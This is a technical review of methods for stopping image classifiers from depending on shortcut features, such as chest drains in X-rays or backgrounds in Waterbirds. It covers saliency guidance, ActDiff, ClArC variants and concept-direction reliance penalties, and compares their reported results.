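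The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. When the ResNet-18 was trained without guidance, a stronger shortcut raised its accuracy on the first test set and lowered it on the second, so the network had learned to rely on the shortcut.

The researchers then added one of four objectives to the training loss. All four use an exact outline of the clothing. Two change the input images, and two constrain the network's vanilla gradient map.

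| Objective | What training adds | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The network must name the item when a uniform background replaces everything else | image |
| Uncertainty | The network must give all ten classes equal probability when a disc covers the item | image |
| Invariance | A penalty on saliency outside the item | map |
| Alignment | A penalty on differences between the map and the item's outline | map |

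Sufficiency is a form of foreground-only training, although the network continues to see the complete images as well.

To measure reliance, the researchers tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut. They defined *foreground preference* as

Φ = *A*(foreground only) − *A*(shortcut only),

where *A* is accuracy. For example, a network that is right on 70% of the clothing-only images and names the item that goes with the shortcut in 90% of the shortcut-only images has a preference of −20 points. If training changes these figures to 75% and 45%, the preference becomes +30 points. The two accuracies also need to be read separately, because the difference can rise when both fall. This often happened with the uncertainty objective.

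The two map objectives, invariance and alignment, improved the maps most. They raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Sufficiency improved the maps only modestly, but it raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and shifted the networks toward the clothing most reliably. A developer who chose a method by its maps would therefore have picked one that changed the model less.

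Even the improvement in the maps was partly specific to the saliency method used in training. It carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients with respect to the pixels. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the image and measure how the output changes.

The design favors guidance in two ways. For each objective, the researchers tested five penalty weights and reported the one with the best accuracy on the random-shortcut test set. This selection can produce a small gain even if guidance does nothing, so the 1.6-point gain may be overstated. Foreground preference also favors sufficiency, because the clothing-only test images are made the same way as the extra training images. The network may do better on them partly because it has seen that format. Its higher accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is stronger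 evidence that its reliance changed.

### Where foreground-only training failed

Sufficiency worked best for the colored square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the clothing. In both cases, removing everything except the item also removes the shortcut. The gains were smaller and less consistent with a color cast, because the cast also covers the item and so remains in a foreground-only image.

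Cropping a radiograph to the lungs would likewise leave the scanner's contrast in place. The map objectives performed closer to sufficiency on color casts, but they did not solve the problem either.

Guidance did not noticeably help when the training images contained no shortcut, and it helped little when the shortcut was weak. Where it reduced reliance on a strong shortcut, accuracy often fell on images where the shortcut still predicted the correct label. This loss is expected, but it means a successful correction can look like a failure on an ordinary test set. Combining all four objectives did not give the sum of their separate benefits, although the researchers did not tune the combination as a whole.

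They also tested the new maps' faithfulness by deleting pixels in order of importance, then in reverse order, and comparing how long the prediction lasted. Faithfulness did not consistently rise and fall with any of the other results. With the strongest background shortcut, the sufficiency objective improved both accuracy and foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. With the strongest colored-square shortcut, the combined objective improved accuracy, foreground preference and the location of the saliency, but faithfulness again fell.

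Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in the second case the maps shifted toward the clothing more than the network's behavior did. The unguided network's maps could be more faithful because they highlighted the square that network relied on. The results were similar whether the researchers replaced pixels with an average value or added noise to them.

The data are synthetic and not medical, with exact outlines and shortcuts that the researchers already knew. A radiologist's box is only approximate, and a hospital's data may contain shortcuts nobody has noticed. The transformer showed the same overall pattern but had less room to improve because it was more accurate to begin with. The study used only vanilla gradient maps for guidance, so guidance through Grad-CAM might give different results.

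### Chest X-rays from two hospitals and two views

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found a similar separation between saliency maps and model behavior in medical images. This earlier study created two tasks in which the shortcut reversed between training and testing.

The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in radiographs from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, and in testing 90% came from the NIH. The marked region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two sources differed visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the cases were X-rayed from one direction (front to back or back to front), and in testing 90% were X-rayed from the other. The marked regions were boxes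 around the disease.

The researchers compared five ways of using these regions with ordinary training:

- *Masked training* scrambles the pixels outside the region.
- *ActDiff* penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for the scrambled image and for the complete one.
- *Adversarial training* has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two sets of activations apart.
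- *GradMask* penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the region.
- The *Ross penalty* uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities instead.

The table shows averages over ten training runs. Overlap is the IoU between the marked region and the brightest pixels of the vanilla gradient map.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
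|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.20, which indicates that it relied strongly on something that accompanied the X-ray's direction. ActDiff raised the AUROC to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 that ordinary training reached when direction and disease were unrelated. ActDiff had changed the network a great deal, but the network's maps overlapped the disease no better than before. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its AUROC was 0.49, which is chance, so it had removed the misleading ranking without teaching the network to recognize pneumonia.

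Overlap and AUROC did rise together on an artificial task, which was to count crosses in an image with a misleading mark in one corner. In the X-ray tasks, however, the shortcut has no single location. The direction an X-ray is taken from changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, so a network can learn some of the cue from inside the box. Viviano and colleagues add that filters learned inside the box may also respond to similar patterns outside it.

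Healthy parts of the lungs can provide useful context, so low overlap with a box around the disease does not prove that ActDiff's network still relied on a shortcut. The study's main result is that overlap poorly predicted which network would perform well after the shortcut reversed.

The Ross penalty had little effect on the pneumonia maps or the AUROC, perhaps because it was too weak. The researchers tried weights up to 10, while Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 in most of their experiments, although the right weight depends on the network and the images.

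When disease and direction were unrelated, however, ActDiff lowered the pneumonia AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60, and masked training lowered it to 0.50. The researchers chose settings using validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed, which a hospital would not normally have. They caution that their samples were small and the reversals extreme.

### Guiding one layer of a text classifier

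A study of text classifiers shows more clearly how a map can change while the model works much as before. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a transformer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with a penalty when its explanation differed from the words people had marked as important.

They compared local guidance, which used only the last layer's attention values, with global guidance, which used attention rollout or a gradient method to cover the whole network. They then examined the models with explanation methods that had not been used in training. One of these, DecompX, tracks each word's contribution through every layer.

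The map scores in the next table measure how well a method ranks the marked words above the others, where 100 is best. The last column shows F1, a measure of classification performance, on Yelp business reviews, which the model had not seen in training. "Strict" means the researchers required the explanation loss to be close to its lowest achievable value, instead of letting training trade it off against classification.

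| Guidance | Guided map, before → after | DecompX, before → after | F1 on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.5 → 58.4 | 95.1 |
| Last-layer attention, strict | 35.6 → 87.6 | 58.5 → 57.6 | 94.5 |
| Attention rollout, strict | 27.9 → 89.1 | 58.5 → 76.9 | 92.4 |

Local guidance greatly changed the last layer's attention map but left the DecompX scores almost unchanged. A layer-by-layer check found that only the last layer's attention had moved toward the marked words. Earlier layers could already have mixed information from other words into the words that the last layer highlighted.

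Strict global guidance changed the explanations from every method tested, which suggests that the model used different words. But classification got worse on both the original kind of review and new kinds. Without the strict requirement, global guidance barely changed even the map it targeted, because training favored classification whenever the two goals conflicted.

Local guidance slightly improved classification on new kinds of text, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Explanation methods other than the guided one gave little evidence that the model did better because it relied on the marked words. The researchers might have credited the improvement to those words if they had looked only at the guided map and the F1 score.

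Ferreira and colleagues used these other methods to infer what the model relied on, instead of deleting words and measuring the effect, and they studied one model and one task. Their result is still relevant to region guidance because Grad-CAM also measures at a single layer.

### Checking the slope nearby

A gradient describes only one point, so the program can check nearby points too. Heo and colleagues alter the irrelevant pixels during training and require the network to still give the right answer. The alteration can be random noise or the most damaging change that a search finds. For small networks, the program can also calculate a limit on the effect of any change within a set range.

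This approach acts on the output directly, but it becomes harder as the irrelevant area grows. Heo and colleagues analysed a simple linear case with noise, in which *D* irrelevant features all copy the label and one relevant feature predicts it imperfectly, with precision *K*. After training, the relevant feature's weight is *K*/(*K* + *D*). With *K* = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 for 90. The researchers therefore combined altered images with the Ross penalty.

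They tested these methods on photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, a public collection in which about half of the benign lesions have a colorful patch beside them. A network can learn that a patch means "benign" and then misclassify benign lesions without one as cancer. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in each group. The last column is the average of the two groups without patches.

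| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Average without patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Ross penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Most damaging changes | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Both | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

The Ross penalty improved accuracy on benign lesions without a patch, which had been the worst group, but it lowered accuracy on cancers by even more. It mainly made the network classify more lesions as benign, and there is no sign that the network got better at distinguishing benign from cancerous lesions when no patch was present. Worst-group accuracy can therefore rise without the network relying on better features, which is what a rise is supposed to indicate. Combining both methods raised the average by about two points.

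Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the gradient penalty but applied it to the steepest gradient near each training image. Their penalty is

max ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ *ξ*)‖ over all changes *ξ* up to size *ε*,

where *f* is the network, *x* is the image, *m* marks the irrelevant pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In the drain example, a search that reached *d* = 0.5 would find the gradient of 6 that the original penalty missed. If the gradient along the irrelevant pixels stays below some small value *δ* throughout the range, then changing those pixels by a distance *ε* can move the output by at most *δε*. A low penalty then limits reliance itself, at least for changes within that range.

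Finding the true maximum is impractical for a deep network. The researchers tried random samples, a search for the worst change, and a calculated upper limit. Only the upper limit gives a guarantee, and they report it only for relatively small networks.

In tests of behavior, one dataset used small images of skin lesions with an added patch. The patch's color indicated the label in training but was random in testing. Worst-group accuracy was 48.4% with ordinary training, 68.3% with the Ross penalty and 78.1% with the upper-limit version. On the real ISIC photographs, random sampling did best, raising worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 78.2%. It also raised the average over the groups from 82.0% to 87.3%, so it did more than trade accuracy between benign lesions and cancers. With the Ross penalty, the average fell to 72.5%.

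The other two versions scored lower on ISIC, at 66.7% and 71.5%, and the second varied widely between runs. A separate measurement of how much the gradients could change nearby improved little on ISIC, so it is unclear how much of the better accuracy there comes from steadier gradients. The method still needs someone to identify and mark the shortcut. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks on 20% of the training images could be enough, but enlarged masks, which also cover relevant pixels, did the most harm. They also acknowledge that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

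### Training on maps that follow the output

Another response is to use a more faithful kind of map during training. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) divides an image into regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the prediction. This ranking depends on the network's output for partial images, not on a gradient. The method then transforms the image, for example by flipping it, and trains the network to rank the corresponding regions in the same order.

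On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between a transformer's important regions before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27. Its insertion score improved from 0.450 to 0.684, and its deletion score, where lower is better, improved from 0.136 to 0.052. Accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. The overlap, insertion and deletion scores come from the same search that guided the training. Training also included many partial images, so the network may have become better at recognizing such images in general. With a gradient-based map instead, the improvement in how well the map located objects largely disappeared.

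The study also found that average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for another convolutional network. A transformer's accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, rose from 36.1% to 40.9%, compared with 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results suggest somewhat more robust recognition, but they do not show which features the networks relied on.

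The study included no medical images, planted shortcuts or marked regions. Consistency alone would not discourage reliance on a chest drain, because a network that used the drain in both the original and the flipped radiograph would meet the requirement. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) applies the same kind of search to regions that people have marked and penalizes only the influential regions outside them, so the penalty depends on the network's output.

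*CAMAL* (Hundal, 2026) reports that guiding training with object outlines improved both the location of the maps and their faithfulness, meaning how much the highlighted areas affect the decision, with equal or better accuracy on new images. Measuring both makes sense because if a map is faithful and stays inside the marked region, the model must rely on something in that region.

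## How can training stop a decision from depending on a named feature?

Region guidance acts on parts of an image, but a shortcut may not occupy a separate region. A chest drain can cross the edge of a collapsed lung, and a scanner's contrast affects every pixel. Training can instead act on the network's internal activations, so that its output stops responding to a named feature, such as "drain present". This requires knowing which images contain a drain, but not where the drain is.

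### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a classifier computes its pneumothorax score from two features:

score = *w*₁ × lesion + *w*₂ × drain.

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Lesion" means the visible signs of the collapsed lung. In the training data, every patient with a lesion has a drain, and nobody else has one. The target score is 5 for patients with the disease and 0 for everyone else. The table compares two pairs of weights.

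| Patient | Score with weights (2, 3) | Score with weights (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and drain | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Lesion, no drain | 2 | 5 |
| Drain, no lesion | 3 | 0 |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of patient, so both classifiers fit the labels perfectly, but their predictions differ on the other two kinds. The classifier with weights (2, 3) gives an untreated patient with a collapsed lung a lower score than a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain.

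Any two weights that add up to 5 fit equally well, and more images of the same kind would not change that. If training starts from (0, 0), it changes both weights by the same amount at every step and ends at (2.5, 2.5).

Adding the penalty *λw*₂² to the loss makes (5, 0) the best solution for any positive *λ*, because it is the only pair of weights adding up to 5 that has no penalty. The weights (2, 3), for example, have a penalty of 9*λ*.

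The answer is this clean only because the lesion is enough to fit every label. Suppose instead that the lesion is too faint to see in one diseased patient out of five, although all of them still have drains. Without a penalty, the weights with the smallest squared error are now (0, 5), so the score depends entirely on the drain. If the squared error is averaged over the diseased patients, the best drain weight with the penalty is

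*w*₂ = 1/(0.2 + *λ*),

which is 0.83 for *λ* = 1 and 0.10 for *λ* = 10. A stronger penalty leaves less reliance on the drain but never quite removes it. The classifier also starts to miss the patients with faint lesions, whom it had previously detected only by their treatment.

### From a concept to a direction

In a real network, no single weight represents the drain. Each layer turns an image into a long list of activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to find directions in this space that correspond to concepts people understand. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, using their activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

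The network's sensitivity to the concept is then the slope of the logit in that direction,

∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

where *a* stands for the activations, *h* computes the logit from them, and *v* is the concept direction. TCAV, the method that detected reliance on a hospital tag in hand X-rays, reports the share of a class's images for which this slope is positive.

In one of the medical tests by Kim and colleagues, a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV indicated that the network's score for mild disease was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that is typical of a more severe grade. The doctor who reviewed the result wanted to tell the model to give that sign less importance, but TCAV can only measure a model's sensitivity, not change it.

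The direction that best detects a concept can also be the wrong one to act on. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations. A patient's size raises both equally, and a drain raises only the first, by 1. A patient of size *t* has the activations (*t*, *t*) without a drain and (*t* + 1, *t*) with one. Subtracting the second activation from the first detects the drain perfectly, and corresponds to the direction (1, −1). But adding a drain moves the activations in the direction (1, 0).

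If a classifier's score is the sum of the two activations, it does not change along (1, −1), because one activation rises as the other falls. A penalty on that direction would be zero even though adding a drain raises the score by 1. A penalty on (1, 0) would push the first activation's weight to zero, and the score would then ignore the drain.

If patients with and without drains are the same size on average, the difference between their average activations is (1, 0), which is the direction needed. This method, called the difference of means, works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If every patient with a drain also has a lesion, the difference of means in the two-feature example is (1, 1), which mixes the drain with the lesion. A penalty on that direction would reduce *w*₁ + *w*₂, the sum that has to stay at 5. The developer therefore needs some images in which drain and disease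 do not go together, even if the main training set has none.

### Removing the direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used concept directions to correct networks that had learned a shortcut. Their framework, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), has two versions.

The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no retraining. It inserts a step into the finished network that replaces the activations *a* with

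*a* − (*v* · *a*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*,

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average activation of images without the artifact. Every image then has the same, artifact-free value along *v*, and nothing changes in the directions perpendicular to *v*. Anders and colleagues acknowledge the strong assumption behind this, which is that all other concepts lie in those perpendicular directions. If the direction for "drain" also carries some information about the lung edge, the projection removes that too.

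The augmentative version, A-ClArC, continues training the model instead. It adds the artifact's direction to the activations of images without the artifact, including images of other classes. In the two-feature example, this would create artificial patients with a drain but no lesion, so the drain would no longer predict the label.

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024), a later variant, limits the damage from projection by applying it selectively. A condition computed for each image determines which artifacts the network suppresses, and images that do not meet it keep their original activations.

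### Penalizing the response

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, objected that both versions of ClArC alter activations and so correct the network's use of the artifact only indirectly. Their method, Right Reason ClArC or RR-ClArC, adds the square of the network's sensitivity to the training loss:

(∇*h*(*a*) · *v*)².

This is the penalty *λw*₂² from the two-feature example, with the drain's weight replaced by the slope of the output along the concept direction. To keep that direction valid during training, the researchers freeze the chosen layer and all the layers before it, and train only the later ones.

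They first compared ways of finding the direction. In three datasets, they could add the artifact to an image and see how the activations moved. In a VGG-16 network, a direction based on the correlation between activations and artifact labels had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average movement. For yes-or-no labels, this direction is the same as the difference of means. Directions from support vector machines and other standard classifiers stayed below 0.6, and networks corrected with them were also less accurate on images with the artifact. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) likewise found that directions describing how activations change worked better for RR-ClArC than directions from classifiers.

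Dreyer and colleagues then compared the correction methods on two tasks. In one, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers had brightened some of the training images from one age group. In the other, networks classified skin lesions, and some images of one class had a message hidden in the least significant bits of their pixel values, where people can hardly see it. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16, in percent, on clean test images and on test images that all had the artifact.

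| Training | Hand X-rays, clean | Hand X-rays, brightened | Skin lesions, clean | Skin lesions, hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8 | 49.8 | 76.2 | 34.9 |
| Ross penalty | 78.8 | 49.8 | 76.7 | 42.8 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 49.0 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 | 69.0 | 75.2 | 49.5 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 57.0 |

Using a concept direction instead of image regions can help when an artifact has no specific location. Brightness affects the whole image, so the mask for the Ross penalty had to cover the whole image too, and the penalty made no difference. The methods that used a concept direction recovered most of the lost accuracy. When the artifact did have a location, such as a shirt collar in celebrity photographs, the Ross penalty came much closer to matching RR-ClArC.

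Across three networks and four datasets, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied for the highest in the other. Some of its leads were small, and it sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. For a ResNet-18 on hand X-rays, clean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71.1%. P-ClArC was less predictable. It worked almost as well as RR-ClArC for VGG-16 on hand X-rays, but it reduced an EfficientNet's accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

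The sensitivity scores also improved. For VGG-16 on hand X-rays, the share of images with a positive slope along the artifact direction fell from 0.86 to 0.52, where 0.5 would mean no consistent influence. But training had penalized that slope directly, and the share doesn't reflect how large the slope is. The accuracy on brightened images is better evidence, because brightening changes only one feature of the image.

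RR-ClArC can also correct a single class. An ImageNet network should not use a printed timestamp to recognize a tench, a kind of fish, but it may need similar features to recognize a digital clock. Applying the penalty only to the tench score preserved accuracy on clocks and similar classes, while A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered it. A chest X-ray network that reports both pneumothorax and medical devices would need the same selective correction.

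The method increased VGG-16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for the Ross penalty, because it computes the extra gradient only from the output back to the chosen layer. The researchers left open how to choose that layer.

### The reliance penalty

In 2026, Fel and colleagues generalized RR-ClArC's penalty and used it without freezing the network. They work at Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting AI models and so has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises its platform, Silico, for finding and removing confounders, among other things. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the enterprise price at $1,000 per seat per month.

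Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer. The part of the network up to that layer is the encoder, and the part after it, which turns activations into a score, is the readout.
2. Run images with and without the concept through the encoder. Subtract the average activation of the second group from that of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the concept direction *v*.
3. For each training image, measure how the score responds to a change along *v*.
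4. Square the responses, average them, multiply by *λ* and add the result to the training loss.
5. Recompute *v* at regular intervals, because the encoder is changing too.

The researchers tried seven ways to measure the response in step 3, most of them adapted from saliency methods. Three of the seven show the main differences. Here, *s* is the readout and *z* is an image's activation.

| Version | Response |
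|---|---|
| Gradient | the slope of the score along the direction, ∇*s*(*z*) · *v* |
| Gradient × input | that slope multiplied by the amount of the concept in the image, *z* · *v* |
| Swap | the change in the score when the image's amount of the concept is replaced by another image's |

Fel and colleagues call the third version "Shuffle". For a chest X-ray, it would take the activations of a patient with a drain, replace the drain value with that of another patient, who may not have a drain, and compare the scores before and after the swap.

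With a linear readout, all seven versions agree because the slope is the same everywhere, so every response is the concept's weight multiplied by something that does not depend on the weights. In the two-feature example with a drain weight of 3, and drains in half the patients, the average squared response is 9 for the gradient version and 4.5 for each of the other two. All three are zero only if the drain weight is zero, and adjusting *λ* can offset the difference in size. The researchers prove that if some solution fits the labels as well as possible without using the concept, all the penalties select solutions of that kind.

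When the readout is nonlinear, the swap version can detect reliance that the gradient and gradient × input versions miss. The score in the earlier example contains the term 4(3*d*² − 2*d*³), where *d* is the brightness of a drain. This term is flat at *d* = 0 and *d* = 1, the only values in the training data. If the readout has this shape along the drain's direction, the gradient and gradient × input versions are both zero. The swap version compares the two ends, where the score differs by 4. If half the patients have drains, a random swap changes the drain value half the time, so the average squared response is 8.

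In all versions, the penalty has to act on the score, not on the training error. Fel and colleagues show that, with squared error and a linear readout, a penalty on the slope of the error disappears whenever the network fits the labels exactly, even if it relies only on the unwanted concept. In the two-feature example, the weights (0, 5) make no errors in training, so the squared error is at its minimum and its slope is zero. Such a penalty would leave the drain's weight at 5.

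### Birds on the wrong background

The main test with images used Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Fel and colleagues built their own version with 2,066 training images, in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. As in the two-feature example, either the bird or the background was enough to predict the training labels.

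The network was DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The researchers found the background's direction using 128 extra images of 64 birds, each on both kinds of background, without using the bird labels. They tested on 256 other birds, each also shown on both backgrounds. They reported worst-group accuracy over the four combinations of bird and background, averaged over three training runs.

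Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training of the whole network, and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalty at the last layer, depending on the version. Each test bird appeared over both land and water, so a network that still relied heavily on the background would have failed on waterbirds over land or landbirds over water.

The researchers also show Grad-CAM maps of waterbirds on land, in which the highlights spread over the background after ordinary training and concentrate on the bird after training with the gradient × input penalty. The training did not target these maps, as it did in studies of region guidance, so they are a somewhat more independent check. But they are selected examples, and Grad-CAM can highlight places that have no effect on the output. The claim that the network's reliance changed rests on its accuracy when the background was switched, not on the maps.

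The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of version. When the researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only a readout, all seven versions raised worst-group accuracy above 94%. In a separate comparison, also with a frozen network, the difference of means gave about 90%, while a direction from a logistic classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. Another direction, chosen only for how well it predicted the background, gave 61% to 63%. This is the same problem as in the patient-size example. If the penalty acts along a direction in which the background barely moves the activations, the readout can still use the background.

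The task was easier in this experiment than it would be in a hospital. The shortcut was known in advance, and the backgrounds were pasted in, so they could be changed without changing the bird. The 128 extra images also contained the combinations missing from the training data. Someone who had such images could label the birds and add them to the training set, which would give the network at least some evidence that the background was unreliable. Real radiographs seldom come in matched pairs with and without a drain. However, the same paper also tests its method on chest drains in CheXpert, and a procedure called Reveal2Revise can find images that contain an artifact with less manual work.

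### Unused or erased

A network can lower its response to a concept by keeping the concept in its activations but no longer using it, or by no longer encoding it. In the two-feature example, the drain's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its value. Setting the weight to zero leaves the drain encoded but unused. Making the drain feature zero for every patient erases it, so the weight no longer matters.

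Both approaches stop the decision from depending on the drain. If the network encodes the drain but the decision doesn't use it, the developer can still read from the activations whether a patient has one, and another output of the same network can report it. If the encoder has erased the drain, the layer no longer contains that information, and it may also have lost any useful feature that the network encoded in a similar way.

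The versions of the penalty encourage different results. The gradient × input version includes the amount of the concept, *z* · *v*, so the encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking that amount. The gradient version includes only the slope. If the readout's units output zero unless their input is positive, the slope depends on the activations only through which units are active. Fel and colleagues show that the gradient penalty then gives the encoder no training signal, so it can only change how the readout uses the concept. Their bird experiment used smoother units, for which this holds only approximately.

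The results for birds fit this account. After training with the gradient penalty at the last layer, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly (AUROC near 1). With gradient × input, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird. In the most accurate versions, detection along the original direction fell toward chance and a newly trained nonlinear detector also failed, which suggests that the encoder had erased information about the background.

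The results also depended on the layer. When the researchers applied the penalty at an intermediate layer, the background remained detectable in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but worst-group accuracy was somewhat lower, ranging from 85.9% for gradient × input to 93.8% for swap. A developer can use gradient × input without erasing the concept by treating the amount *z* · *v* as a constant when computing the update, so that the penalty no longer trains the encoder to shrink it.

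### Keeping the direction up to date

The penalty acts along one direction, but the network can learn to represent the same concept along another during training. The response along the old direction then falls to zero while the output still depends on the concept. Similarly, a network can satisfy a penalty on its saliency map and still use the shortcut.

Dreyer and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the layers that determine the direction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that, with ClArC, a new representation may no longer line up with the computed direction, which would undo the correction. Freezing prevents this, but it also stops the early layers from learning better features of the disease.

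Fel and colleagues let the whole network train and recompute the difference of means from the same paired images, every 100 steps in their main experiment. The updates have to be frequent enough to keep up with changes in the representation. In a run with the gradient × input penalty and an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the response to the background grew back between them. A low penalty is therefore not a reliable sign of success, and a developer has to measure the response along a freshly computed direction and test the network on altered images.

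### Rules that depend on the image

The same penalty can apply to some images and not to others. Fel and colleagues trained readouts on a frozen DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, to follow rules such as "rely on the dog's tongue when it is visible, otherwise on the ears". The penalty for a feature is added only when the image meets the rule's condition. The concepts in these rules came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few hundred features, only a few of which are active for any one image, so nobody had to mark tongues or ears in the images.

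To check that the readouts followed such rules, the researchers hid parts of the photographs and measured the change in the logit. For comparison, they also hid areas of the same size elsewhere in the image. For photographs of chain saws, they had trained one readout to rely on the saw and another on the wood. Hiding the saw lowered the saw readout's logit by about 63%, and hiding the wood raised it. Hiding the wood lowered the wood readout's logit by about 75%, while hiding the saw barely affected it.

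The penalty could also make a classifier rely on something irrelevant. Under one rule for golf balls, the classifier had to rely on a watermark when the photograph had one and on the ball otherwise. In photographs with a watermark, hiding the watermark lowered the logit by about 33%, while hiding the ball lowered it by about 6%. The penalty works equally well for a sensible rule and a bad one, so the person who writes the rule has to judge which features count as medical evidence.

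## How well does shaping features work on medical images?

Fel and colleagues also applied the reliance penalty to chest drains in CheXpert. The drains were real, unlike the pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds, but the researchers selected patients so that a drain perfectly predicted pneumothorax in the training set. That set had 576 patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax.

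The researchers froze RAD-DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on chest X-rays, and trained only a linear readout on its activations. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training data balanced across the four combinations. They used 56.0% as the benchmark for a successful correction. A reliance penalty along a drain direction computed from labeled images closed most of the gap. Older methods that delete the direction from the activations did too, so the penalty had no clear advantage here.

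The benchmark is low, because random guessing would be right about half the time in every group. The frozen network may be the reason. Li and colleagues found that foundation models with a simple classifier on top could not detect small pneumothoraces unless a chest drain was visible. If the network's activations contain little information about the lung edge, a readout that stops using the drain has little other information for detecting a pneumothorax.

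The test set was also small. With 25 patients in each group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 56% runs from about 37% to 73%.

### Letting a language model choose the features

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers computed the direction without drain labels. They again used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something a person can recognize, such as a tube.

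Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, and they kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without pneumothorax. For each feature, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) looked at the five radiographs on which it was most active, with the active areas highlighted, and scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers tried two sets of instructions:

- The *tube* instructions explained that every pneumothorax case had a drain and asked whether the feature marked a tube or line. The researchers kept 24 features.
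- The *spurious* instructions asked whether the feature marked anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. They listed medical devices as an example but did not mention drains. The researchers kept 38 features, including some for electrode wires, printed text and image borders.

The chosen features then replaced the drain labels. Software ranked 600 other radiographs by how strongly these features responded, and paired high-scoring with low-scoring images that had the same diagnosis. The average difference between paired images gave one direction, and the main ways these differences varied gave more. Penalizing eight directions worked better than penalizing one, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. Because each group had only 25 patients, a small lead over balanced training is weak evidence that the penalty works better.

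The language model found the drains. Its eight directions captured about 98% of the length of the drain direction computed from labels, whereas eight random directions would capture about 10%. But its scores for single features were less consistent. Six of the 24 features kept under the tube instructions fell below the cutoff under the spurious instructions, although a tube is not evidence of pneumothorax under either set. The 98% figure also doesn't rule out that the eight directions include a sign of the disease, which the penalty would then suppress too.

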